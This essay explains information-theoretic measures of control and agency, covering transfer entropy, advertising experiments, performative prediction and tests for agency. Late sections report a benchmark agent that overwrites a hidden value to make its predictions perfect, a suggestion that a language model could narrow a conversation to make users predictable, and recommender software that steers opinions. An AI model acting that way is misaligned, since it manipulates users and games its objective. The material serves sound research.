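| Apparent transfer entropy | The cell's last 16 states | 0.080 |
| Complete transfer entropy | The cell's last 16 states and its right neighbour | 0.193 |
| Complete transfer entropy, short history | The cell's last state and its right neighbour | 0.521 |
| Information flow | The cell's last state and its right neighbour, both imposed | 0.523 |

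The information flow is about half a bit because, under the rule, the left neighbour alone determines whether the cell changes when the right neighbour is 0, which is roughly half the time. When the right neighbour is 1, the cell changes whatever the left neighbour does.

The transfer entropies with a long history are much lower because most of the row settles into a repeating background pattern. Each cell in the pattern repeats a cycle of at most four steps, so its last 16 states are enough to predict the next one, and the neighbours' states add almost nothing to the prediction. But the neighbours keep the cycle going. A cell with only two states couldn't produce a four-step cycle on its own, and changing its left neighbour would often change its next state.

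Transfer entropy is high mainly at "gliders", disturbances that travel through the background pattern. A cell's own past does little to predict a glider's arrival, but the state of the neighbour the glider has already reached predicts it well. Information flow is about as high in the background as in the gliders, because every cell follows the same rule. Lizier and Prokopenko conclude that information flow shows which cells affect which, while transfer entropy shows where new information is moving.

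Complete transfer entropy is higher than apparent transfer entropy in this system because the right neighbour's state determines whether the left neighbour matters. The left neighbour's state is less useful to someone who doesn't know the right neighbour's state.

With a short history, complete transfer entropy comes within 0.002 bits of the information flow. A cell's next state depends directly on its present state and those of its two neighbours. Holding only the cell's present state and its right neighbour fixed makes the same like-for-like comparison as the adjustment formula. The small difference arises because neighbouring cells are slightly correlated in the record, and the interventional calculation removes that correlation.

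Transfer entropy approximates the interventional number when the analyst conditions on all the other direct causes, includes only the part of the past that has a direct effect, and has observed the important combinations. The first two conditions require the analyst to know most of the causal structure already. Apparent transfer entropy from a cell two places away looked much like that from the immediate neighbour, although a cell that far away can't affect the outcome within one step. Lizier and Prokopenko suggest adding causes one at a time, starting with the most informative, but left testing this method to later work.

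Even in this simple system, the automaton never produced all the combinations needed to calculate information flow from the record when the researchers allowed for the possibility that a cell depended on two neighbours on each side. They had to use the rule itself instead.

Complete transfer entropy can be calculated without every combination in the record, but it can then miss a real cause. Lizier and Prokopenko give the example of a short circuit, which starts a fire only if there is flammable material nearby. Other things, such as an overturned oil stove, can also start a fire. If a short circuit near flammable material is never the only trigger in the record, the transfer entropy from short circuits to fires will be zero.

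### One bit, two sources

James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2016), in *Information Flows?*, object to reading transfer entropy as an amount of information that moves from one place to another. In their main example, somebody tosses a fair coin at every step. If it lands heads, a lamp changes from on to off or from off to on, and if it lands tails, the lamp stays as it is. (They use two series of zeros and ones, but the logic is the same.)

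The transfer entropy from the coin to the lamp is 1 bit, since someone who knows the lamp's present state and the toss can predict its next state exactly. But neither the toss nor the lamp's past helps predict that state on its own. Because the bit comes from the two together, James and colleagues argue that it is wrong to describe it as information passed from the coin to the lamp.

The second example works like the staircase lamp, except that both switches are set at random at every step. Each switch has an apparent transfer entropy of zero, but its transfer entropy is 1 bit if the analyst also conditions on the other switch. Adding the two conditional values would give 2 bits, although the lamp's state contains only 1 bit.

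The underlying mistake is to think that conditioning on a variable simply subtracts its influence. Conditioning does remove information that two sources share, but it also adds information that is available only from both together. Tian, Hou and colleagues (2022), in *A unified theory of information transfer and causal relation*, write this as an equation:

T(A → E) = I(A; Eₜ₊₁) + interaction

The interaction term is positive if the output and the external state's past are more informative together than separately, and negative if they mostly carry the same information. For the coin and the lamp, the sum is 0 + 1 = 1 bit.

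The critique is right about how to divide credit, but it is a weaker objection to using transfer entropy as a guide to causes. If an experimenter held the lamp's present state fixed and forced the coin to land heads instead of tails, the lamp's next state would always change, so a score of 1 bit is correct for that experiment. Intervening doesn't settle how to divide credit either. Ay and Polani's information flow also gives each of the two staircase switches a full bit if the experimenter sets the position of the other, and James and colleagues suspect that it has the same problem as transfer entropy.

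### Testing the estimates against experiments

Advertising is a good place to test these methods because companies have both detailed records and large randomised experiments. An analyst can estimate an ad's effect from the records, then compare the estimate with the experiment's result.

Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, ran experiments on the ads that eBay bought next to search results. People who click on such an ad are often about to buy anyway. The returns were a fraction of non-experimental estimates. When the search included a brand name, the ads had no measurable short-term benefit, probably because someone who searches for "eBay" is already going to the site.

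The eBay researchers randomised 210 media markets rather than individual people. Gordon and colleagues point out that the study therefore couldn't test methods that compare similar individuals. They tested these methods on 15 Facebook campaigns from 2015, each with between 2 million and 140 million users. For each campaign, they set aside the control group and tried to recover the ad's effect from the test group alone, by comparing users who had seen the ad with similar users who hadn't.

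In the retailer's campaign, people who had seen the ad bought about 3.2 times as often as people who hadn't, an apparent lift of about 216%. (The paper lists this as 316%, which is the ratof the two rates, not the increase.) The researchers then grouped users by their estimated chance of seeing the ad and compared users within each group. When they estimated this chance from age, gender and other Facebook data, the lift was 140%. Adding census data and users' activity on Facebook changed it only slightly, to 143%. Adding a "match score", which summarised thousands of behavioural variables, lowered it to 99%. The experiment had given a lift of 73%, with an uncertainty range of 49% to 103%, which includes the final estimate.

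Other campaigns went much worse. These are the lifts in purchases for five of them, numbered as in the study:

| Campaign | Estimate after adjustment | Experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11 | 7.1% | 8.6% |
| 4 (the retailer) | 99% | 73% |
| 1 | 94% | 30% |
| 9 | 1,724% | 2.4% |
| 15 | −13% | 2.4% |

For half of the campaigns with purchase data, the estimates were consistently wrong by more than a factor of three. Most were too high, but some were too low, so an advertiser couldn't correct them by dividing by a standard number. No method was consistently best.

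The usual checks did not reveal the problem. After matching, the users who had seen the ad closely resembled those who hadn't on the variables the researchers could measure, but the two groups could still have differed in ways nobody had measured.

Gordon and colleagues calculated how informative a missing variable would have to be to explain the error. For the retailer's campaign, a variable that explained as little as the census data would have been enough. For campaign 9, the missing variable would have needed 5 to 10 times the explanatory power of all their variables together. Only 6.6% of the test group saw that campaign's ads, and the researchers suspect this let Facebook be unusually selective.

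### Five thousand variables

*Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) used far more data than the previous attempt. It analysed 663 Facebook experiments with more than 5,000 variables for each user, including Facebook's own estimate of how likely the user was to respond to the ad, which helps determine who sees it.

They tried two methods. In propensity score matching, a model estimates each user's chance of seeing the ad, and the analyst compares users with nearly equal chances. Double machine learning combines such a model with a second one that predicts whether the user will buy, and corrects for some of the errors that flexible models tend to introduce. The researchers used deep neural networks for both. These were the median lifts:

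| Outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Propensity score matching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding an item to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Double machine learning and propensity score matching usually came closer to the experimental results than a raw comparison did. But the estimates from double machine learning still differed significantly from the experimental results in about 75% of cases, and those from propensity score matching in about 89%.

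The researchers believe the problem is the data, not the models. Facebook decides who sees an ad through a separate auction for each ad space, using information that changes from moment to moment. To correct for that selection, an analyst would need to know what information the system had about the user at each auction, and platforms typically don't keep those records. Most of the 5,000 variables described the user on the Sunday before the campaign began, so collecting the same variables for more users would not fill this gap.

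There is some evidence that better records would help. Gordon and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Tunuguntla, who built a system for bidding on ads and so had detailed data on every auction. Tunuguntla estimated the effect of the advertiser's bids instead of the effect of seeing the ad, and the result matched a randomised experiment.

Adjustment has also worked outside advertising. In 1986 the economist Robert LaLonde compared estimates of the benefits of a job-training programme with the results of an experiment, and found that many methods failed to match those results. According to the earlier Facebook study, Imbens showed in 2015 that improved methods could reproduce the experimental results from LaLonde's data. Adjustment is probably harder in advertising, because the software that chooses who sees an ad is designed to find people who are likely to buy. This creates an association between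 seeing the ad and buying even if the ad has no effect, and the analyst has to remove it.

### Predicting the result of an experiment

A newer approach learns from past experiments instead of comparing users. In *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement* (2023, updated April 2026), Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer treat each experiment as one data point. They trained a model on 2,226 experiments at Meta, Facebook's parent company, to predict a campaign's measured effect from features such as its budget, its industry and how many people clicked on the ad. The model can then estimate the effect of a campaign that had no control group.

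Common causes are useful in this method. If campaigns with high click rates have tended to have larger or smaller effects in past experiments, the click rate helps predict the next campaign's effect, whatever the reason for the pattern. This is true even if clicks reflect people's existing intentions rather than the ad's influence, which would bias an ordinary comparison.

On campaigns that the model hadn't seen, its predictions explained 88% of the variation in extra purchases per dollar. The industry's usual measure, which credits an ad with any purchase that follows a click within seven days, explained 19%. If an advertiser judged each campaign by whether its effect passed a threshold, decisions based on the model would differ from those based on the experiment in 8% to 12% of cases, compared with 12% to 20% for the usual measure.

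The method still depends on experiments. The model explained 37% of the variation when trained on only 50 experiments and 72% when trained on 400. The method also assumes that new campaigns resemble old ones. The model's accuracy fell by 25 percentage points when it predicted the results of travel companies' campaigns after training only on other industries, and by about 21 points when it predicted results from a year missing from its training data. A platform that relied on the method would therefore have to keep running new experiments as its advertisers and software changed.

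## What changes when the output is itself a prediction?

An agent's prediction can change the outcome it predicts, so its accuracy doesn't show whether the agent foresaw that outcome or helped to cause it. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) use the term "performative" for predictions that influence their own target. In their example, a bank expects a loan applicant to default and charges a high interest rate to cover the risk, and the high rate makes default more likely.

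### A forecast that makes itself true

Suppose a newspaper publishes the chance, f, that a town's petrol stations will run dry by the weekend. News of a likely shortage sends drivers out to fill their tanks, so the actual chance is

p = 0.3 + 0.5f

If the newspaper publishes a forecast of 0%, the chance is 30%. If it publishes 30%, the chance rises to 45%, so the forecast is too low. Only a forecast of 60% matches the resulting chance, since 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6.

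In a second town, nobody pays attention to the newspaper. In a third, only the fuel company does, and it sends extra deliveries when the forecast is high.

| Town | Chance of a shortage | If the forecast is 0.6 | If the forecast is 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drivers react | 0.3 + 0.5f | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Nobody reacts | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| The fuel company reacts | 0.9 − 0.5f | 0.6 | 0.9 |

A newspaper that publishes 0.6 every week is right in all three towns, because the stations run dry in 60% of weeks. You can't tell from its record that the forecast causes shortages in the first town and prevents them in the third. The forecast never varies, so its observational control information is 0 bits everywhere. If a fair coin decided each week between publishing 0 and publishing 1, the interventional control information would be 0.19 bits in the first town, 0 in the second and 0.21 in the third.

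A forecast that varies can also fail to show whether it influences the outcome. Suppose the 0.3 in the first town's equation becomes 0.4 in weeks when a delivery is late and 0.1 in other weeks. The newspaper knows about the deliveries and publishes 0.8 in the late weeks and 0.2 in the others, and shortages occur at those rates. In another town, nobody reads the forecast, and late deliveries alone raise the chance of a shortage from 20% to 80%. The newspaper would publish the same numbers there and be right just as often. If half of all weeks have a late delivery, the forecast carries 0.28 bits about shortages in both towns. Comparing weeks with the same deliveries doesn't help tell the towns apart, because the forecast is the same in all such weeks.

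*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) has a much more general result of this kind. It constructs predictors that shape the data and still make predictions that no efficient test can distinguish from the true outcomes.

*Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes when past data can reveal a forecast's influence. Someone must have recorded the forecasts, and it helps if the forecaster added some randomness to them. Discrete forecasts can also be enough. If a bank rates applicants only as low or high risk, two applicants just on either side of the cutoff are nearly alike but get different ratings. Past data may not reveal the influence of a continuous forecast that depends only on the circumstances, like the newspaper's.

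### Can a public forecast always be right?

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible because any forecast with enough authority would change the economy it described. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, formally replied in 1954. They showed that an accurate public forecast exists whenever the outcome changes continuously with the forecast.

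Simon's argument can be drawn as a graph with the forecast on the horizontal axis and the outcome on the vertical axis, both from 0 to 1. A diagonal line marks where the two are equal. The curve showing the outcome that follows each forecast starts on or above the diagonal, because no outcome is below 0, and ends on or below it, because none is above 1. If the curve has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point comes true.

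Real responses often have breaks. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) gives the example of a model that predicts long-term unemployment, where people with a high predicted risk are more likely to get a place on a training programme. Suppose an office trains everybody whose forecast is at least 50%, and that training cuts one jobseeker's risk from 80% to 40%. No forecast for this person can be right, because any forecast of at least 50% leads to training and a risk of 40%, while any lower forecast leaves the risk at 80%.

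The 80% forecast is wrong, but it is the one that gets the jobseeker trained. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) makes the same point about epidemics. A frightening forecast can prompt drastic public health measures and then look mistaken because the measures worked.

### The accurate forecast and the best-scoring forecast

Perdomo and colleagues set out to describe what a forecaster should aim for when forecasts have effects. They write D(θ) for the distribution of people and outcomes that results from using a model with settings θ. As they point out, this is an interventional distribution, the result of do(θ). The model's performative risk is its average error in the world that its own use creates:

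PR(θ) = average of ℓ(Z; θ), with Z drawn from D(θ)

where Z is a case and ℓ is the error the model makes on it.

A model is performatively stable if no other model would have done better on the data the first model produced. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower performative risk. The two can differ, as they do for the first town's newspaper. Suppose an editor scores each forecast by its squared distance from the outcome, counting a shortage as 1 and no shortage as 0.

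| Forecast | Chance of a shortage | Average squared error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.20 |

The forecast of 0.6 is stable because, in a town where shortages happen in 60% of weeks, no other number fits the record better. But a forecast of 1 has the lowest error of all. It causes shortages in 80% of weeks, so it is 20 percentage points too high, but the outcome is easier to guess than at 60%.

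"Optimal" here refers only to the forecaster's score. If the editor wanted to keep the petrol stations open, the best forecast would be 0, even though it is 30 points too low.

Forecasters usually respond to errors by retraining, which means fitting the model again to the latest data. A newspaper that started with a forecast of 0 would see shortages in 30% of weeks and publish 0.3, then 0.45, then 0.525, and so on towards 0.6. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining leads to a stable model if the measure of error is well behaved and the world doesn't react too strongly to changes in the model.

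A stable model can perform very badly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which methods that search for a stable model end up at the one with the highest performative risk. The same thing happens in a town of very nervous drivers, where the chance of a shortage is 0.1 + 0.8f and f is the forecast chance. Retraining leads to a forecast of 0.5, the only one that matches the resulting chance of a shortage, but its average squared error of 0.25 is the highest of any forecast. Forecasts of 0 and 1 would each have an error of only 0.10, because they make a shortage either very unlikely or very likely.

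### Performative power

*Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) distinguishes two ways for a firm to predict well. It can learn, by fitting its model to the world as it is, or steer, by changing the world to fit its model. Suppose the newspaper in the first town has been publishing 0.6 and considers switching to 1. A forecast of 1 would have an error of 0.40 on the existing record, but an error of 0.20 once published. The improvement of 0.20 comes from steering, and the newspaper would never discover it by only studying its records.

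How much a firm can gain from steering depends on how far it can move people. Hardt and colleagues call this its performative power:

P = max over actions f of (1/n) Σ E[ dist( z(u), z_f(u) ) ]

Here z(u) is what person u does now, z_f(u) is what the same person would do if the firm took action f, and dist measures how different the two are. The formula averages this difference over all n people for each action and takes the largest average. An investigator has to choose which actions to include and what behaviour to measure, just as an experimenter has to choose a protocol and an external state.

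Performative power is an interventional measure, but its units are those of the behaviour, such as minutes spent watching videos, rather than bits. It also measures each person's change before averaging. Suppose equal numbers of people watch news and sport, and an update makes everyone switch to the other. The audience figures stay the same, so the update carries 0 bits about what a randomly chosen viewer watches, but performative power counts every viewer's switch. The staircase lamp is a similar case.

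In practice, researchers compare the averages of two groups. This comparison can miss changes that cancel out, so the result is a lower bound on performative power.

Hardt and colleagues also study a simple model of competition, in which people change their behaviour to get a better prediction from a firm. A monopoly has the most performative power, because people will go to as much trouble as the service is worth to them. When two firms offer perfect substitutes, performative power can fall to zero. Real platforms are rarely perfect substitutes, so measuring their power requires an experiment.

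### Rearranging search results

A search engine's ranking is partly a prediction of which result a user will want, and users tend to click on the first one. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. The case depended partly on how many clicks a website loses when Google moves it down the page.

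Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured this without Google's cooperation. They wrote a browser extension that rearranged search results on the user's own computer, and 85 volunteers used it for their everyday searches between September 2023 and January 2024. For each search, the extension hid the page for about 40 milliseconds, chose an arrangement at random and then displayed it. Some arrangements left the page unchanged, while others swapped two of the top three results or hid the advertisements and shopping boxes. If someone repeated a search, they got the same arrangement, so they never saw the results change places.

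The researchers discarded each volunteer's first four days and any clicks they couldn't classify reliably, which left 45,625 clicks, nearly all on Google. Google's top result received 43% of clicks in its usual place and 24% when it was second. When it was third, it lost more than half of its clicks. On searches where Google showed a shopping box, advertisements, boxes and a drop of one place together reduced the top result's clicks by 66%.

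If a fair coin decides whether Google's top result appears first or second, the coin flip provides only about 0.03 bits of information about whether the next click goes to that website, even though appearing second reduces the website's clicks by 44%.

In every arrangement, the result in first place got the most clicks on average. If a search engine used clicks to check its ranking, they would therefore appear to support almost any order of these results. Google's ranking did contain information about relevance, though. Its top result got more clicks in first place than its second or third result did when the extension moved it there.

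The researchers had contacted the volunteers personally, so the sample of users wasn't random. However, the Commission had found an effect of similar size in the UK for a drop of two places. The design also assumes that a rearranged page doesn't affect how someone behaves on later searches, which is plausible for small, occasional swaps that nobody notices. A permanent change could have a different effect, because users might learn to scroll further or move to another search engine.

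### AI summaries above the results

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, used a similar method in a larger experiment on AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google usually places above its search results. They recruited 1,065 people in the United States and followed them for up to two weeks. Their extension removed the overviews for one randomly chosen group and left the page unchanged for another. A third group went to Google's conversational AI Mode, but so many of its members dropped out that Agarwal and Sen treat that group's results as exploratory.

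Overviews appeared on about 42% of searches. On those searches, people made an average of 0.38 clicks on ordinary results if they saw the overview and 0.61 if the extension had removed it, so the overviews cut clicks by 38%. On searches that didn't trigger an overview, the two groups clicked equally often, as expected if the overviews caused the difference. In a later account, Agarwal and Sen put the reduction at 39.8%.

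Agarwal and Sen don't calculate performative power, but their figures give a lower bound for it. The difference of 0.23 clicks on 42% of searches comes to about 0.1 clicks per search. Because they assigned people rather than single searches to each condition, they could also check for slower reactions, which had to be assumed absent in the ranking experiment. They found no change in how often people searched. Removing the overviews didn't change people's satisfaction with their searches either.

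The observational evidence is consistent with this. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that users clicked on a search result in 8% of visits to pages with an overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. On its own, this comparison could reflect the kinds of questions that trigger overviews. A simple factual question might lead to an overview and few clicks even if the overview had no effect on clicking.

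### An agent that reads its own outputs

Drivers and search users react to somebody else's predictions. An agent can also react to its own predictions if it records its outputs and uses that record to infer its situation.

Ortega and Braun, in *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions*, argue that an agent must not learn about the world from its own actions the way it learns from observations. They compare the agent to a statistician who fits a model to data and then uses the model to simulate more. The statistician wouldn't add the simulated data to the real data, because the simulation only reflects the model's existing assumptions.

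Their rule applies to an agent that is unsure which of several possible worlds it is in. After each step, the agent updates the probability of each world, m:

P(m | history) ∝ P(m) × Π P(oₜ | m, earlier steps, aₜ)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and the product covers every observation, oₜ. The actions, aₜ, appear only as conditions that help explain the observations. An ordinary update would also multiply by the probability that an agent suited to world m would have chosen each action. Ortega and Braun leave that factor out because the agent's own choice is an intervention, do(aₜ), and so is not evidence about m.

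A simulation tested the rule with two possible worlds. In world 0, each observation is 0 with a probability of 60%, and an agent suited to that world chooses action 0 in 90% of cases. In world 1, these probabilities are reversed. An agent starts out undecided, picks a world at random in proportion to its current beliefs, and acts as if it were in that world. If it counts its own action as evidence, each action changes the odds between the worlds by a factor of 9, while each observation changes them by only 1.5, so it takes six contrary observations to outweigh one random choice. Agents that did this sometimes became certain of the right world and sometimes of the wrong one. Agents that followed the rule always settled on the right world, but took roughly ten times as long.

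### Imitating somebody who knows more

The same error can arise when a model learns by imitating an expert. Pedro Ortega and colleagues studied the error in 2021 in models that learn to continue recorded sequences.

Suppose one of two fuses, A or B, has blown. An electrician uses a tester to find out which, replaces it, and the lights come back on. A model learns from thousands of written records of such repairs, but the records don't include the tester's readings. In half of them the electrician replaces A, in the other half B, and the lights always come back on.

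Now the model has to do the job without a tester. It imitates the electrician by writing "replace fuse A" with a probability of one half. Then it reads what it has written. In the records, the lights came on every time an electrician replaced fuse A, so the model predicts that they are on now. But its choice was a guess, and the real chance is 50%:

p(lights on | A replaced) = 100%

p(lights on | do(replace A)) = 50%

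The electrician's choice carries 1 bit of information about which fuse had blown, while the model's choice carries none. The model mistakenly treats its own guess as if the electrician had made it.

An agent that followed Ortega and Braun's rule would still consider both fuses equally likely to have blown after it replaced A. If the lights stayed off, it would conclude that B had blown. But it would also need to treat other people's actions as evidence. If a real electrician replaced fuse B, that would be strong evidence that B was faulty. The agent therefore has to know who took each action as well as what happened.

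One remedy is to train the model on its own repairs as well as the electrician's. Half of its guesses would fail, so it would learn that they provide little evidence.

### When a prediction becomes a command

Language models first learn to predict text, much of which people wrote while carrying out tasks. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes how developers turn these predictions into actions by connecting the model to a runtime. This software finds commands in the model's text, such as a web search or a piece of code, and runs them. It then adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there.

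Whether such a prediction controls anything depends on the runtime. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a model's output contains a command to delete a file. If the runtime is permitted to run the command and always does, the output carries 1 bit about whether the file still exists a minute later. In a chat window with no runtime attached, the same text carries 0 bits. The agent's output is the deletion if we draw the agent's boundary to include the runtime, and only the text otherwise.

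*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* argues that models trained on records of other people's work can write fluently about a plan yet predict poorly what will happen when they carry it out with particular tools. This is a broader version of the mistake with the fuses. The paper accepts that further training on the model's own actions can reduce the problem. It contrasts these models with brains, which evolved to control a body and make predictions to control it better.

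### Finding out the answer or fixing it

An agent that can act can either find out what will happen or decide what will happen. Csaky (2026) proves in *Prediction and Empowerment* that both routes can lead to perfect predictions.

An agent has to predict where a covered dial will point tomorrow. The dial has 16 positions, numbered 0 to 15 and all equally likely. The agent could lift the cover, see that the dial points to 11 and predict 11. Or it could turn the dial to 0 without looking and predict 0. Both predictions will be right, but in the second case the agent has learned nothing about where the dial was.

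Csaky's theorem gives the least an agent must know. Let Q be the dial's original position, V its final position and M everything the agent remembers. If the agent can predict V perfectly, then

I(Q; M) ≥ I(Q; V)

A perfect prediction means that the agent's memory determines the final position, so the memory must contain at least as much information about the original position as the final position does.

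| What the agent does | Possible final positions | Least it must know about the original position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leaves the dial alone | 16 | 4 bits |
| Moves it down by one if it is on an odd number | 8 | 3 bits |
| Turns it to 0 | 1 | 0 bits |

An agent that erases more of the original position needs to find out less. Similarly, the newspaper that published a forecast of 1 gained by pushing the town towards an outcome that was easier to predict.

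The two control numbers separate the extreme cases. The agent that looks and leaves the dial alone resembles the rooster. Its announcement carries 4 bits about the final position, but making it announce a different number would not move the dial. The agent that always turns the dial to 0 resembles the perfect thermostat. Because its action never varies, the action carries 0 bits in the ordinary record. If an experimenter made it turn the dial to a randomly chosen position, the action would carry 4 bits.

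Csaky built a small benchmark to show what can go wrong if prediction is an agent's only goal. The agent can either inspect a hidden 4-bit value or overwrite it, and both options lead to perfect predictions. An agent that minimised prediction error chose to overwrite the value. When a later task required the original value, it succeeded only 6.2% of the time, which is the 1 in 16 expected from guessing. An agent that Csaky also rewarded for reducing its uncertainty about the hidden value inspected it and always succeeded. The first agent's choice depended on a tie-break, and it would have inspected the value if that had taken less effort. So the benchmark shows that a reward for accuracy gives predictors no reason to avoid overwriting things, but not that they generally prefer to do so.

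Csaky suggests that a language model could similarly make a user's next answer predictable by restricting the conversation to a few options, without ever finding out what the user wanted. To tell whether an agent learns the outcome or causes it, Csaky proposes limiting what the agent can do and checking whether its predictions get worse. If someone locked the dial, the agent that looks at it would still be right every time, while the agent that relies on turning it to 0 would be right one time in 16.

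## Can either number tell us whether something is an agent?

Neither number can identify an agent by itself. A falling rock can have more control information than a person with no reason to act, and a wind-up toy can have exactly as much as a live animal. A more promising test is to change what a system's actions lead to and see whether it adapts, or to scramble its information about its surroundings and see whether it survives.

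In the definitions of control information, "agent" means only the side of the boundary that the outputs come from. In this section, it has its more usual meaning of something that acts to achieve a goal.

### Rocks and idle gardeners

Something that controls its surroundings more isn't necessarily more of an agent. Suppose eight cars stand in a row under a cliff, and an experimenter picks one at random and drops a rock on it. The rock isn't trying to do anything, yet its path carries log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information about which car ends up with a dented roof, while the perfect thermostat's heater carried only 0.5 bits about the temperature of its room.

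MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, in *Agency from a causal perspective*, give the example of Mr Jones, who turns on a sprinkler because it makes his grass green. In a wet summer he might never use it, so his output would never vary and the observational number would be 0 bits. The interventional number would also be 0, because the rain would keep the grass green whether an experimenter forced the sprinkler on or off. Yet Mr Jones would be just as much an agent as in a dry summer, when the sprinkler could carry a full bit of information about the grass.

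MacDermott and colleagues count influence as only one of several dimensions of agency. They consider the most important to be adaptation, which here means changing one's behaviour when its consequences change. They also treat agency as relative to the variables in the model. If the sprinkler broke, Mr Jones would have no agency over the grass but could still walk around his garden.

*A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (2026) sets three conditions for agency. If S is the present state, A the action and S′ the next state, they are:

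- H(A | S) > 0, so the present state doesn't fully determine the action.
- I(A; S′ | S) > 0, so the action adds information about the next state.
- Predicting forwards in time leaves a different amount of uncertainty from predicting backwards.

A rock can meet all three conditions. Suppose it breaks loose from one of four ledges, bounces left or right at random, and rolls into the valley on that side. The ledge doesn't determine the bounce, the ledge and bounce together determine the valley, and knowing the valley isn't enough to work out the ledge. But a chess player who always makes the same move in the same position fails the first condition if S describes the position.

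The second condition uses the observational number with the present state held fixed, so a common cause of the output and the outcome can satisfy it. For example, the rooster's crow still carries 0.115 bits about the sunrise for a listener who knows only whether it is dark.

*From Prediction to Self* (2026) uses a similar quantity, but conditions it on the history so far. It describes a minimal neural system whose actions affected its next observations but whose internal state hardly recorded that it had acted. A probe of that state detected only 12.3% of the periods just after an action, which was close to chance. A system can therefore affect its surroundings without keeping track of its own actions.

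### Looking for a boundary

These measures assume that somebody already knows which variables belong to the agent. Unsupervised agent discovery, a method from 2025, tries to find agents in recorded data without that knowledge. It looks for a Markov blanket, a set of sensors and outputs that separates the inside of a system from the outside. For example, the weather affects a thermostat's wiring only through the temperature sensor, and the wiring affects the room only through the heater setting. The boundary condition is

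I(next internal state; next external state | internal state, sensors, outputs) ≤ ε

where ε is a small allowance for leaks, since no real boundary is perfect. The method has five steps:

1. Drop the variables that hardly ever change.
2. Group the rest into clusters that share a lot of mutual information.
3. Test whether each cluster has a boundary.
4. If the tests fail, try again with fewer clusters.
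5. Sort the variables in each cluster into sensors, outputs and internal variables.

In trials with simple simulated controllers, the method merged agents that interacted or shared resources. It needed many samples and was likely to misclassify variables that rarely changed. It also treats separate solar panels as a single agent if they respond to sunlight in the same way.

An unrecorded common cause can also lead us to draw the boundary in the wrong place. Two thermostats in different houses might look like parts of one system if the record left out the outdoor temperature. An experimenter able to intervene could determine the causal structure. For example, shading one solar panel would change its output but not the others'.

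Even a correctly placed boundary doesn't show that an agent is inside it. *Understanding Agency through Markov Blankets* points out that rocks have clear boundaries, which usually last longer than those of living things. It suggests that agents differ from rocks because they constantly exchange information with the world.

But systems with no goal can exchange information too. LuValle and colleagues tried 2,000 pairs of simple cell rules, with one rule for the cells inside a boundary and the other for the cells outside. None of these systems had a task, yet in 1,625 of them, changes crossed the boundary in at least one direction and also persisted inside while the researchers held the surroundings fixed.

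### A mouse and a wind-up mouse

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions affected the world differently. The paper contrasts agents with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse that starts in the middle of a row of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it chose 75% of the time and otherwise slides the other way. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

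0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%

If the mouse chooses left, it has a 30% chance of getting the cheese. When a fair coin flip determines the direction, the direction carries 0.12 bits of information about whether the mouse gets the cheese.

If we replace the mouse with a wind-up toy that always turns right, the interventional number is still 0.12 bits. The mouse and the toy differ only in what normally determines the direction they turn, and an experimenter who forces the direction overrides that.

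To tell them apart, the experimenter has to change what the choice leads to, by altering the ice or the usual place of the cheese. The mouse also needs repeated trials to learn about the change. Once it has learned, an ideal mouse would do better than the toy in two of these four worlds:

| Chance of moving as chosen | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Mouse's choice | Mouse gets the cheese | Toy gets the cheese |
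| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 75% | 90% | Right | 70% | 70% |
| 25% | 90% | Left | 70% | 30% |
| 75% | 10% | Left | 70% | 30% |
| 25% | 10% | Right | 70% | 70% |

The interventional number is 0.12 bits in all four worlds. If the experimenter moved the cheese once, without warning, the mouse and the toy would both still turn right. Kenton and colleagues therefore distinguish changing a variable's value once from changing the mechanism that produces it every time.

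Further experiments can show what the mouse wants. If its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, it stops adapting to changes in the ice, so it must have cared about its position only as a way to get the cheese. The experimenter also has to check that the mouse stops adapting to the cheese when its choice no longer affects its position. If it kept adapting, it couldn't be doing so because of the consequences of its choices.

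This test can distinguish an aim from a side effect. Kenton and colleagues consider software that recommends content to maximize predicted clicks. Its designers might use predicted clicks instead of real ones so that the software has no incentive to change people's opinions. But if the predictions come from past users' data, a change in how recommendations affect opinions would change the predictions, and therefore what the software recommends. Kenton and colleagues say the software would then be influencing people in a goal-directed way.

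The method is guaranteed to give the right answer only under strong assumptions, including that every agent responds optimally to every change. It can also treat two agents as one, such as a person and a robot that share a goal. The results depend on which variables the experimenter includes. If the experimenter left out the cheese, the mouse's position would look like its goal.

### Does a finished program count?

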